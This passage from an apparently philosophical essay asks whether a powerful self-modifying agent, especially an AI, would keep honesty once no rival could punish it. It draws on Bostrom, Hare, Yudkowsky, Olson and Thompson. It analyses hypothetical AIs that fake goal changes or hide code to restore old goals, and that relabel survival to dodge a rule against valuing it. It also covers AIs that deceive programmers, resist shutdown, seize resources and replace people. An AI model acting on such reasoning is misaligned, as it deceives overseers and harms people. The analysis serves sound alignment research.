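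Bostrom's own version allows four exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win other people's trust, or to please or frustrate people who care what its goals are. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts from compassion. Or it might delete part of its goals to save storage, if that part will almost never affect a decision. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes another exception, an agent that wants only to press the left-hand button as often as possible. Each press makes it want to press the right-hand button instead, until it has pressed that one. If it protected its goal by never pressing the left-hand button, it would achieve nothing.

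### The same reasoning applied to honesty

The argument covers final goals, not the subgoals that serve them. Suppose the merchant's only final goal is profit, and she can rewrite herself. On the earlier figures for a powerful agent, with J at 30, dropping her honesty would gain her 24. Dropping her interest in profit would probably cost her far more. She decides both by asking which future version of herself would make the most money, so the better she protects her final goal, the less safe her honesty is.

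A trait is *reflectively stable* if an agent that has it and can rewrite itself would choose to keep it. Wanting profit is usually reflectively stable, but a rule against lying usually isn't if someone has merely added it to an agent that otherwise maximises profit. The rule restricts what the agent says, not how it designs a successor, so the agent will choose the design it expects to make the most money.

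Designing a successor also removes C, the effort of changing, as an obstacle to dropping the rule. The agent has to write the successor's code from scratch, and leaving the rule out need not take more work than putting it in. The rule is then worth including only if T + J is at least G. The weak agent would include it, since its T + J of 130 is more than its G of 40, but the powerful agent would leave it out, since 35 is less than 60.

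*Existential Indifference* (2026) discusses a similar difficulty. It proposes building an AI with a rule that keeps its own survival out of its reasoning about means. The rule is a built-in prohibition because a mere preference against survival could be outweighed. But the paper calls it an open problem whether the prohibition would stay in place as the AI improved itself. The AI might also get around the rule by thinking of its survival as "task continuity" or "operational integrity", so that the rule never applied. Similarly, a merchant with a built-in rule against lying could come to think of some of her lies as advertising.

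### How a means can become an end

Ground would be false of the merchant if she had come to value honesty for itself. Parents often teach children to tell the truth by praising and punishing them, long before the children can see any other reason for it. Many of these children grow up to dislike lying even when nobody could find out. People sometimes choose such a change knowingly. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, and expects to come to love the child for its own sake.

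MIRI explains people's sense of honour by evolution. Keeping promises helps people who will deal with each other again, but the benefits of a good reputation come much later. Natural selection could not easily produce genes that made people keep only the promises that would help their reputation. A general distaste for lying and cheating could evolve more easily, though it sometimes leads people to keep promises at a loss, and occasionally to choose death over dishonour.

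MIRI doubts that AI training would produce the same shortcut. It compares honour to curiosity: a capable AI will find ways to learn what it needs to know, but it need not enjoy murder mysteries. It could likewise get whatever benefits promise-keeping offers without anything like a sense of honour. If training did make an AI value something like keeping deals, MIRI expects the result to resemble real deal-keeping about as much as a taste for ice cream resembles an interest in having descendants. Honour varies even among humans, since people everywhere have the idea of a promise but not every culture expects its members to keep deals with strangers.

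This is a good reason not to assume that an AI would have human honour, but it doesn't rule out some other broad aversion to lying. Trainers, like natural selection, can't easily produce honesty that switches off exactly when it stops being useful. Never lying might be simpler for an AI to learn than recognizing when people can check, though how often this happens needs to be tested by experiment.

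Human honour also lasts because people don't value honesty as a way of having descendants. A person who keeps a promise at some cost to her chances of having descendants has therefore made no mistake by her own standards. The merchant, by contrast, chose honesty for profit and still cares about profit. A trait is more likely to outlast its usefulness when the agent that has it doesn't share the purpose for which it arose, as with evolved honour and often with honesty that parents instil for their own reasons. The same could be true of an AI whose developers trained it to be honest so that they could sell it.

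### Giving oneself a new goal in order to be trusted

An agent could also create this separation deliberately. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but sees that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would probably see this too. So it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and about what its programmers want. It later makes its code easier to read so people can tell that the change is real.

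Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI could make 100 units of paperclips if it had the future to itself, and 50 if it also served its programmers. The programmers have a 10% chance of letting it run if it keeps its current goal, and a 90% chance if it changes its goal to include serving them. It can then expect to make 10 units if it keeps its goal and 45 if it changes, so changing is better by its old standard. Once it is powerful, it could make 100 units by changing back, but it no longer judges by paperclips alone, and goal-content integrity now gives it a reason to keep the new goal.

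Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would hold in most such cases: the agent expects that changing its goal would serve the old one better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. An agent that quickly became the most powerful one around would not care how others treated it, so it would probably keep its original goal.

An agent that did need other people's trust would still rather fake the change to its goal, or hide a program that would later restore the old one. Its reformed self would not want the old goal restored, and would have to search its own code for the program. Other people would also worry about a hidden program, and would trust the agent less. An agent that can rewrite its goals may also have less reason to protect its reputation by keeping promises, because it can break a promise and then rewrite itself to win back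 people's trust.

Such an agent also wouldn't necessarily make itself completely honest. In another of their examples, an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one. If they can't tell which it is, they will only raid the fields. Suppose the AI loses 10 from a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence will reveal a weak castle, and it will lose 50 on average. If everyone knows that it can lie, nobody will believe its announcements, so attackers will only raid the fields and it will lose 10. An agent that chose its final goals for their usefulness might therefore commit itself to keeping promises but not to telling the truth.

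### Honesty as one goal among several

An agent may give up honesty even when it is a final goal, because most agents have more than one such goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its whole set of goals. The same is true of preserving honesty. Suppose the merchant now values both profit and her own honesty, and values staying honest for the rest of her life as much as a profit of 30. She won't give up her honesty for a gain of 24, but she would for a gain of 50, because that trade serves her goals taken together even though it sacrifices one of them.

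Miller and colleagues describe how an agent could come to oppose its original goal through changes it agreed to. A paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both products equally. They then meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they calculate that peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. The original paperclip-maker now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, though each change was sensible by the goals it had at the time. It could have avoided this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept another that was worse by its original goal. But people who wanted it to be honest would have less reason to trust it if its old goal kept that kind of influence.

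### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality.

Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints that day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she stops, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting the means to any goal she has. On this view, she is not irrational on either day.

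A natural objection is that Marian acts irrationally on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses. Southan and colleagues reply that it is normally irrational to leave yourself without something you will need to achieve a goal, but not when the missing thing is the goal itself. If Marian had thrown away her paint, she would still have wanted a blue wall the next day and been unable to finish it. Since she loses the goal instead, she never fails at a goal she still has.

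This reply seems to change what Marian wants. On the first day, she wants the wall to be blue, not merely to avoid failing at whatever she wants at the time, and the wall will stay unfinished whether or not she later cares. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out the philosopher John Broome's *Instrumental Requirement*, which helps to locate the mistake. If someone intends an end, and believes that the end depends on some means and that the means depends on her intending it, rationality requires her to intend the means. So while Marian intends the wall to be blue, she must intend to press the button.

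But she could also satisfy Broome's requirement by immediately giving up her intention to have a blue wall. The requirement rules out having a goal while knowingly arranging to lose it, but not simply ceasing to have it. So Southan and colleagues may be right about a person who has a change of heart. They are less convincing about an AI that edits its own code, because the AI has to decide on the edit while it still has the old goal.

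The disagreement is partly about how an agent judges its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) defines three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent judges later events by whatever utility function it will have then, so it could do well by giving itself a very easy goal. An *ignorant* agent judges by its present function but predicts events without considering that it might modify itself, so it may change its goal without seeing the harm. A *realistic* agent judges by its present function and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour. Only the realistic agent reliably has Bostrom's reason for protecting its goals.

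Gallow and Tarsney both give that reason some support. Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would choose if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires. He finds that it would be somewhat more likely than chance to choose options that preserve its desires, but he finds no such bias towards survival or acquiring resources, which are also on Bostrom's list. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of a paperclip maximiser, which would probably leave the world with fewer paperclips if it became a paperclip *minimiser*. He also argues that knowing which means are useful for most goals helps us predict an agent's behaviour more when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. But the agent in Tarsney's model has a fixed ranking of outcomes, and Gallow also judges an agent's choices by the desires it has when it makes them.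 Someone who shares Southan and colleagues' doubts could question whether rationality requires an agent to judge its future that way. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that such arguments also need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

If Southan and colleagues are right, a merchant who valued honesty for itself could stop valuing it without being irrational. She could just as rationally stop caring about profit and stay honest. But they don't predict that agents will abandon their goals, and a change that isn't irrational may still be one she has no reason to make. The argument for discarding honesty works only if the merchant has such a reason, and she has none if honesty is her only final goal. Their view matters more if her values might drift or someone offers to alter them, because she would make no mistake by letting them change.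 She might still resist because she thinks honesty is worth valuing, which is a matter of ends-rationality.

### Wanting less lying and refusing to lie

Even an agent that never stopped valuing honesty might lie, depending on what exactly it valued. If its goal is to minimize lying in the world, or to minimize its own lies, it can sometimes serve that goal best by lying. The agent Carlsmith describes has instead accepted a constraint on each of its acts, and won't lie now even to prevent five of its own lies later. The table compares agents of these kinds. The first two have no other final goals, and the last two also want profit.

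| | Lie once to stop other people telling five lies? | Lie once to stop itself telling five lies later? | Remove its own honesty for profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants as few lies as possible in the world | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wants to tell as few lies as possible | No | Yes | No |
| Accepts a constraint against lying | No | No | Yes |
| Accepts constraints against lying and against removing either constraint | No | No | No |

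Decisive power makes the first agent especially dangerous to deal with. If the people of the merchant's city tell a million lies a year, she could prevent many of them by tricking people into giving up their telephones and newspapers. The second agent has no reason to do this, but it could meet its goal perfectly by never speaking again, which is also not what people usually want from an honest ruler.

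A constraint against lying rules out such bargains, but goal-content integrity doesn't protect the constraint. The paperclip-maker keeps its goal because keeping it leads to more paperclips. An agent that merely refuses to lie isn't trying to bring anything about by refusing, so it has no similar reason to ensure it will still refuse tomorrow. If it also wants profit, it has a reason to remove the constraint, which it can do without lying.

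The last agent in the table closes that gap, but its second constraint has to cover building successors and hiring spokesmen as well as editing its own code. The agent also has to avoid describing the removal of its honesty as routine maintenance. It could instead have a final goal of remaining someone who refuses to lie, which falls under Bostrom's exception for goals about one's own goals. That goal would give it a reason to find and close gaps in its constraint, though a large enough profit might outweigh the goal.

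The constraint and this goal can conflict. Suppose someone threatens to turn the merchant into a habitual liar unless she tells one lie today. The goal favours telling the lie and the constraint forbids it, so she will lose the constraint if she obeys it. Nobody could make that threat against an agent with decisive power, so in this respect power would make it easier to stay honest.

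## Distrust of one's own judgement as a reason to stay honest

A merchant who doesn't value honesty itself could still have a reason to tell the truth after she owns the city, because she may be bad at judging which lies would benefit her. J measures how much such mistakes would harm her, and it doesn't depend on anyone else's power to punish her. On the earlier figures, the powerful agent stays honest only if J is at least 54, so its honesty depends heavily on how reliable its judgement is.

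### Archangels and corrupted hardware

In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), the philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as "don't lie", which their upbringing has made part of their character. At the critical level, they work out what would be best overall for everyone affected. They also use critical thinking to choose which simple principles to live by.

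Hare imagined two extreme characters. The *archangel* has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. He sees the consequences of every option at once, so he doesn't need principles or good habits. The *prole*, whose name comes from George Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically at all and has to get his principles from other people. Everyone else is a mixture of the two. How much a person should calculate depends on which he resembles more, and someone who overrates himself may calculate when he should follow principles, and act wrongly as a result.

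Ordinary people need principles partly because they lack time and information, as Railton also noted. Hare added that people "cook" their critical thinking to suit themselves. Someone in trouble easily persuades himself that a lie would do him a lot of good and others little harm, when an impartial look would show that the indirect harm was much greater. A firm disposition to be honest guards against this, through feeling as well as belief. Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he is sure that he ought to lie, but he feels guilty about it and thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt.

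Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, suggests an evolutionary explanation for some of this biased reasoning. Humans may have evolved to challenge those in power, sincerely believing themselves morally better, and then to use power for their own benefit once they have it. They don't plan to do this, but ancestors who did it left more descendants. If so, seizing power *seeming* good for the tribe is weak evidence that it would be. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He thinks people who know about the fault should adopt rules against the behaviour it produces, and he regards this as consequentialism applied to one's own way of deciding.

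This gives a benevolent ruler a reason to distrust herself, but it gives a selfish merchant much less reason to. If the merchant's mind is built to find excuses for whatever benefits her, it serves her goal quite well, and she has to worry about ordinary mistakes instead.

Both writers also make the reason to stay honest depend on a defect in the agent. The archangel lacks the defect and would lie whenever lying was best. Yudkowsky would not ask a society of AIs with well-calibrated judgement to follow the human rule, and he thinks a well-designed AI would no more develop a tendency to be corrupted by power than its transistors would start to bleed.

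### How often a lie that seems best is best

G. E. Moore made an older version of the argument, which doesn't rely on evolution, in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He was certain that people sometimes ought to break a generally useful rule. But he argued that if keeping the rule is best in a large majority of cases, breaking it in any particular case is probably wrong. He doubted that anyone's judgement could outweigh that probability, because people know too little about the effects of their acts and usually want something that they hope to get by breaking the rule. He therefore thought people should never break such a rule.

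Whether this is right depends on how often lying is best, how often she misjudges it, and how much she gains or loses from each lie. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions when the merchant could lie, lying is best on 10. She spots 9 of these, but she also wrongly approves a lie on 5% of the other 990 occasions, or 49.5 on average. She therefore approves 58.5 lies on average, and a lie that seems best to her is best only about 15% of the time. If a bad lie loses her as much as a good one gains, following her judgement gains her 9 units and loses her 49.5.

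The result is very sensitive to the rate of false approvals.

| Bad lies wrongly approved | Approvals that are right | "Never lie" does better if a bad lie costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.18 times the gain from a good one |
| 1% | 48% | 0.91 times the gain |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9.1 times the gain |
| None (the archangel) | 100% | No cost is high enough, as there are no bad lies |

So Moore's "never" is too strong for a very reliable judge. At a false-approval rate of 0.1%, the merchant does better by trusting her own judgement unless the harm from a bad lie is more than about nine times the gain from a good one.

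Some lies do cause that much harm. *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky's follow-up, warns of acts that occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. Suppose each lie gains 1, but one in 500 also loses 1,000. Each lie then loses about 1 on average, yet someone who tells 100 lies has an 82% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. A liar's good record is therefore poor evidence that lying is safe.

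Power also changes how often lying is best. Many lies were bad for the merchant only because her customers would have found out and left. Suppose that once they can't, lying is best on 200 occasions in 1,000. Her judgement is no better, but she now approves 180 good lies and 40 bad ones. Since 82% of the lies she approves are now good, the argument from rare exceptions gives her a much weaker reason to stay honest.

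### What power does to J

J depends on how many bad lies the agent would approve and how much harm each would do. Better reasoning reduces the number of bad lies approved. If the agent's false-approval rate fell from 5% to 0.1%, J would fall to a fiftieth of its previous value, other things being equal.

Larger stakes increase both the harm from each mistake and the gain from each good lie. If both grow tenfold, the ratio of J to G stays the same. J catches up with G only if the harm from mistakes grows faster, as it might when nobody can limit the damage. Suppose the merchant hides a grain shortage to prevent a panic. When she had one shop, her customers could buy elsewhere, but now the whole city relies on her lie when it plans for winter. A benevolent ruler would count all the resulting hunger in J, while a selfish one would count only the harm to herself.

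An agent with decisive power may also lose its critics. Suppose the merchant, deciding case by case, would approve 50 bad lies, and a business partner who isn't afraid of her would talk her out of 40. If he stops objecting once she owns the courts, she would have to cut the number she approves from 50 to 10 on her own to do as well as before. She would also hear fewer complaints, so her judgement could get worse without her noticing.

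An agent that rewrites itself can introduce new errors. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) analyses agents that can change themselves at any step and have nobody to correct them. The ability to change itself doesn't increase the worst-case loss for an agent that has slightly wrong beliefs or goals but always chooses the best option by its own standards, but the loss can grow exponentially if the agent's choices can fall slightly short of the best.

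The reason is that these agents value later results less than earlier ones. A huge but distant loss counts for little today, so an agent prone to tiny mistakes may accept a change that causes it. Suppose each step is worth at most 1 and each step of delay reduces a result's value by 10%, so the agent's whole future is worth at most 10. If its choices can fall short by 0.01, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps, and by step 67 it can lose everything. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a goal that is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step never loses more than about 0.2. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every such agent would do this badly.

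*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found a milder problem in AI assistants. The researchers let some assistants rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback on everyday tasks, and compared them with assistants that couldn't. Across all the test tasks the researchers generated, the self-modifying assistants had safety failures in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, against 833 for the others. In some of these failures, the assistant stated as fact something the evidence left open. In the runs selected for closer study, the self-modifying assistants also completed more tasks, 47% against 36%, so they were improving on the measure used for their feedback. The researchers were searching for tasks that would produce failures, so these rates don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

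Power could raise or lower J overall. Suppose J was 30 when the agent was weak. If its reasoning becomes ten times as reliable, J falls to 3, and the loss of critics then multiplies that by five, to 15. If each bad lie also does twice as much harm as before, J returns to 30 and the agent should drop its honesty, but if each does four times as much, J rises to 60 and the agent should stay honest. The agent may have no good way to estimate these factors.

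### Repairing the fault instead of keeping the rule

An agent that knows its judgement is faulty could repair it and then drop the rule of honesty. Some faults in AI systems seem easy to repair. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that language models often miss errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. On average, they missed 64.5% of the errors they had the knowledge to catch. But *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" reduces this blind spot by 89.3%, which would lower the share of missed errors to about 7%.

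An AI may not share the human tendency to reason towards conclusions one favours. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of this tendency in politics and found that language models without an assigned persona did not appear to reason as people do. However, the models had nothing at stake in those questions, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI would make excuses for its own lies.

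A repair can also be incomplete. If the merchant cut her false approvals from 5% to 0.5%, she would still be wrong about a third of the lies she approved. And the people who repaired these AI systems were outside them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that training a model on its own output could weaken its safety even when the output contained nothing explicitly harmful, and the researchers added a short phase of safety training to correct this. An agent with decisive power would have to notice such a change by itself.

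The agent would also struggle to measure how often it wrongly approves lies, because it would need to know how those lies would have turned out, and an honest agent never tells them. It could study other people's lies or run simulations, but few if any of those people would have had decisive power. If it told a few lies as an experiment, it would already have given up the disposition it was trying to assess.

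A capable agent might overcome these difficulties. If it became reliable enough, distrust of its own judgement would no longer give it a reason to keep the rule.

### Distrusting the case for the rule

The judgement that one should follow a rule may be as corrupt as any other. *Ethical Injunctions* considers someone who proposes to recalculate, allowing for bias and unforeseen disasters, and to rob a bank if that still seems right. Yudkowsky replies that reasoning about one's own reasoning can be corrupt too. But a critic can make the same objection to the reasoning that led Yudkowsky to the rule.

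The two judgements need not be equally reliable, though. Hare compares moral principles to a rule about seat belts. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to always wear one. A driver needs only the statistics to adopt the rule, but to make a good exception she would have to know that this journey will end in one of the unusual crashes. She can also choose the rule at home, when nothing tempts her to break it. Yudkowsky adds that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always seem to want laxer rules, whereas if their mistakes were random, some would want stricter ones.

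This works less well after the merchant's rise to power. Hare says that people should choose principles for the situations they are likely to meet, and the merchant chose "never lie" for life as a shopkeeper. Cases that were very rare then are now routine, so she has to choose again, with her new interests at stake. Hare says that people who can't choose well may rely on others they trust, and she could still consult someone who would gain nothing from her lies.

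She may have to use her judgement often anyway. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that everyday rules conflict far more often than Hare supposed, so people must think critically very frequently. If the merchant has promised to keep a secret and someone asks her about it, telling the truth may mean breaking her promise, though she can often decline to answer.

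Distrust does not always favour restraint, either. Yudkowsky imagines minds that overestimate the harm their self-interested acts do to others. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen, and would need a rule to benefit themselves even when it seemed wrong. Distrust supports honesty only in an agent that would otherwise lie too much, and someone would have to find out whether that was true of an AI with an unfamiliar mind.

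### A bias the agent does not feel

Even a sound argument for self-distrust may have no effect on an agent that feels certain. Yudkowsky says that people's corrupted judgements look to them like plain facts about the world. If a rule forbids cheating "when it seems like" a benefit to the tribe, people answer that in their case the benefit is real. He therefore words the rule to forbid cheating even when it *would* benefit the tribe.

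The agent can also decide in advance what it will do if it becomes certain that deception is right. *Ethical Injunctions* describes an unfinished AI that must shut itself down if it ever decides that fooling its programmers is right. While its judgement is sound, the AI can see that such a decision would probably mean it had malfunctioned, and that a malfunctioning version would argue against shutting down. So it makes the shutdown automatic, with no chance to recalculate, and keeps the rule when it revises its own code. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not worked out the mathematics of such a rule.

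The guilt that Hare describes works similarly in people, since it can restrain someone who feels no doubt. But an agent that can rewrite itself could delete both the guilt and the shutdown rule. It would keep them only if it still thought, when it wasn't tempted to lie, that a later decision to lie was more likely to be wrong than right. An AI that considered its development complete might no longer think so.

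### How strict a rule distrust supports

Yudkowsky does not endorse absolute rules. In *Ethical Injunctions* he recalls Knut Haukelid, who boarded a Norwegian ferry in the Second World War to sink a cargo of heavy water bound for the German nuclear programme. When a watchman found the saboteurs, Haukelid told him they were escaping the Gestapo, and the man let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him but decided this might endanger the mission. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably would not have built a bomb even without the sabotage, yet he can't bring himself to condemn what Haukelid did.

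Anthropic also stops short of making honesty an absolute rule for its AI model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists a few things that Claude should never do and otherwise relies mostly on Claude's judgement, explaining the reasons in the hope that Claude will agree. According to a passage quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, honesty in general is not one of these absolute rules but should work very much like one, and it rules out even white lies.

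Distrust of its own judgement gives an agent the strongest reason to follow a rule of honesty in everyday cases, where it gives up little by telling the truth. The reason is weaker when the truth would plainly cause a massacre, because wrongly refusing to lie would then be a terrible mistake too. For promises, its strength depends on how hard it is to judge the gain from breaking them. An AI that has promised away a tenth of the universe hardly needs good judgement to see that it would have more by keeping everything, so if having more is all it wants, distrust gives it little reason to honour the promise.

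## Reasons for honesty that remain when no rival is left

On the earlier figures, trust is worth only 5 to the powerful agent. If J is 30, T has to be at least 29 for the agent to stay honest. The premise Power could still be false, because an agent without rivals may want things from the people it rules, from its own copies and successors, or from someone it hasn't met yet. Any of these could raise T, but they could also give the agent a reason merely to treat others well, or to be honest with a few and lie to the rest.

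### Living off people one could rob

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks whether a superintelligence that did not care about people would take everything they have. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Thompson starts with people in a strong position, then weakens that position in stages.

At first, people can punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI buys the zinc as long as punishing a theft would hurt people less than tolerating it. If punishment would hurt them more, their threat isn't credible and the AI steals the zinc.

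In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs are nearby. If it takes everything, people will move their production to a rival and never come back, so a patient AI takes only part of what they make.

When no rival is left, people have no one else to turn to. A patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, because people who lose everything have no reason to go on producing.

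In the last stage, the AI has just one chance to take from people, so it has no future production to protect. People can respond by making only what they need to live on, so that the AI gains almost nothing by robbing them. But they can offer to make more if it pays in advance.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future. Decisive power brings about the first two conditions, so the merchant's subjects would have to rely on her caring about the future, or on her wanting something they haven't made yet.

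The argument about patience comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily and used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit who robbed people and moved on. Olson argues that a bandit who settles down acquires an "encompassing interest" in the place. He gets a share of whatever his victims produce, so he gains by leaving them enough to make work worthwhile and by protecting them from other thieves.

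A simplified version shows how much patience this takes. Suppose people produce *Y* each year. If the merchant seizes all of it, she gets *Y* once and they produce nothing afterwards. If she takes a share *s* every year, and each year counts *d* times as much to her as the year before, she gets

*sY* + *dsY* + *d*²*sY* + … = *sY*/(1 − *d*).

This is more than *Y* if *d* is greater than 1 − *s*. If people produce 100 and she can take 40 without discouraging them, she will hold back if *d* is above 0.6. At 0.9, her taxes are worth 400 to her, but at 0.5 they are worth only 80, so she would seize the 100 instead. She needs more patience if people would recover a little after the seizure. If she could still take 20 a year from them, *d* would have to be above 0.75.

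Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it can back itself up and most of its existence lies in the future. A long life makes patience possible but doesn't guarantee it, since an immortal agent could still care mostly about today. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) challenges Olson's assumption that the settled bandit is something like a profit-maximiser, citing Stalin and Mao as bandits who did settle. This objection is stronger when the argument is applied to human dictators than to the merchant or a paperclip-maker, whose goals fit the assumption well.

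### Restraint without honesty

An agent can hold back in this way and still lie constantly. Olson compares the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and a rancher doesn't need to be honest with cattle. The merchant could keep taxes at 40% for a thousand years while lying about where the money went.

The merchant needs people to believe her only when they have to decide now whether to rely on what she will do later. Olson explains that a ruler collects the most tax in the long run if his subjects are sure he will never seize their property, because they will then make investments that take many years to pay off. If the merchant promises never to take more than 40% of what people produce, and those who believe her plant olive groves that add 50 a year to their output, the promise brings her another 20 a year.

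But once the trees are bearing fruit, she could seize the groves, hire people to tend them, and get nearly 50 a year instead of 20. She would lose only the tax on whatever people would otherwise have planted or built afterwards. So even if she is patient, she has reason to keep the promise only if she expects the tax on future investments to bring her more than the extra 30 a year. That is likely in a growing city but not in one that has already built most of what it will ever need.

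The agent may also gain less from honesty than it should, because people can't be sure of its honesty. Olson says that an autocrat's promises are "never completely credible", since no judge can hold him to them and he may come to care only about the short term. Olson knows of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who always respected property and contracts. An agent with decisive power might do better, since those rulers were mortal and had enemies. Thompson suggests that an AI might cap its own share to encourage people to produce more, but it would have to find a cap it couldn't later remove.

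Even if all this works, it gives her a reason to be honest only about taxes and property, and only towards people whose investments she wants. She could break her promises to pensioners and lie to everyone about the courts, as long as the investors didn't find out or didn't care.

Payment in advance requires still less honesty from the powerful. Thompson takes the idea from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which draws on the reports of about 20 European travellers in late nineteenth-century west central Africa. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came inland for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and could escape to the coast after robbing a village. Villagers could refuse to trade with a caravan that had robbed them, but this didn't stop it from robbing them again. So, as Leeson (2005) explains, they kept very little worth stealing. A caravan that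 had come a long way could then get what it wanted only by giving credit.

In this arrangement, the weaker side makes the promise. The AI must hand over a real payment, and people must be trustworthy enough to make the zinc once paid. The AI must also be willing to wait. If the zinc would bring it 50 and ignoring people would bring it 40, it will pay in advance only if it values the later gain at least 80% as much as an immediate one.

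### When machines can do the work

All these reasons depend on people making something the agent wants. Thompson argues that they still could, even if the AI were better at every task. Its computing power might be more useful for designing spacecraft, so it would gain more by leaving the zinc to people. But this assumes that the AI can't easily build more machines. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI makes capital, such as data centres and the software running in them, an increasingly general substitute for human labour. People also take up land and energy that machines could use.

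Suppose the merchant gets 40 a year in taxes from people living on an island, and machines on the same land would bring her 60 a year after running costs. The table excludes anything she would seize from the people when making the change.

| How much next year counts (*d*) | Value of taxing people | Value of using machines | She replaces the people if the machines cost less than |
|---|---|---|---|
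| 0.8 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

The merchant's patience protected people from robbery, but it now works against them, because the more she cares about the future, the more she will spend on replacing them. Once she has replaced them, she loses nothing if they distrust her, and she has no economic reason even for restraint. Thompson notes that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal what people make, but people would still be in danger if it wanted the land they lived on.

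### What people know

People may also have information that the merchant wants. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, partly because they feared punishment if they didn't. The government took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Mao's immense power over his officials made their reports less reliable.

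Those officials hid the truth mainly out of fear. To get better reports, the merchant would have to show restraint and stop punishing people who brought her bad news. Promising not to punish them and keeping that promise would help, but the officials could believe that promise and still distrust much of what she said about other matters.

The agent's lies would discourage people from telling her the truth only if they suspected her of lying. But even a lie that everyone believes can spoil the information she gets back. Suppose eleven ferrymen each predict correctly 70% of the time whether the river will flood. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. But if she has assured the city, for her own reasons, that there will be no flood, and the ferrymen believe her, all eleven will repeat what she told them and she will learn nothing from asking.

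This gives her a reason not to mislead people about anything she may later need to ask them about. But she could avoid the problem by keeping quiet. Silence would even be better than the truth in one respect, because ferrymen who trusted an honest ruler might repeat her opinion instead of forming their own. She could also keep a few well-informed advisers and lie to everyone else. And she would not need the ferrymen if she could measure the river better than they could, as a superintelligence probably could.

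Some information is harder to measure, such as what people want or how they would react to a new law. A benevolent ruler would need that information more than a selfish merchant would, since she couldn't help people without it.

### Copies, delegates and successors

An agent that governs a large territory probably can't do everything from one place. If it sends a copy of itself to a star ten light-years away, it will wait at least twenty years for an answer to any question it asks. The agent has to rely on the copy's reports, and the copy has to rely on the agent's instructions.

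Gans (2017) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that an AI would have good reason to worry about such helpers. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips considers switching on another AI whose goal is to gain power. The second AI would soon be stronger than the first and would use everything it took to gain still more power, so the first would lose the resources it needs for paperclips. The first AI therefore never switches it on. It would be willing to switch on an AI that only did research, because it could control that one. The research AI wouldn't switch on a power-seeker either, for the same reason.

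The paperclip-maker might try to design a power-seeker that would hand over what it took and then stop. Gans doubts this would work. The power-seeker could never be certain it had finished its job, so it would keep itself running and keep gathering power in case it needed more.

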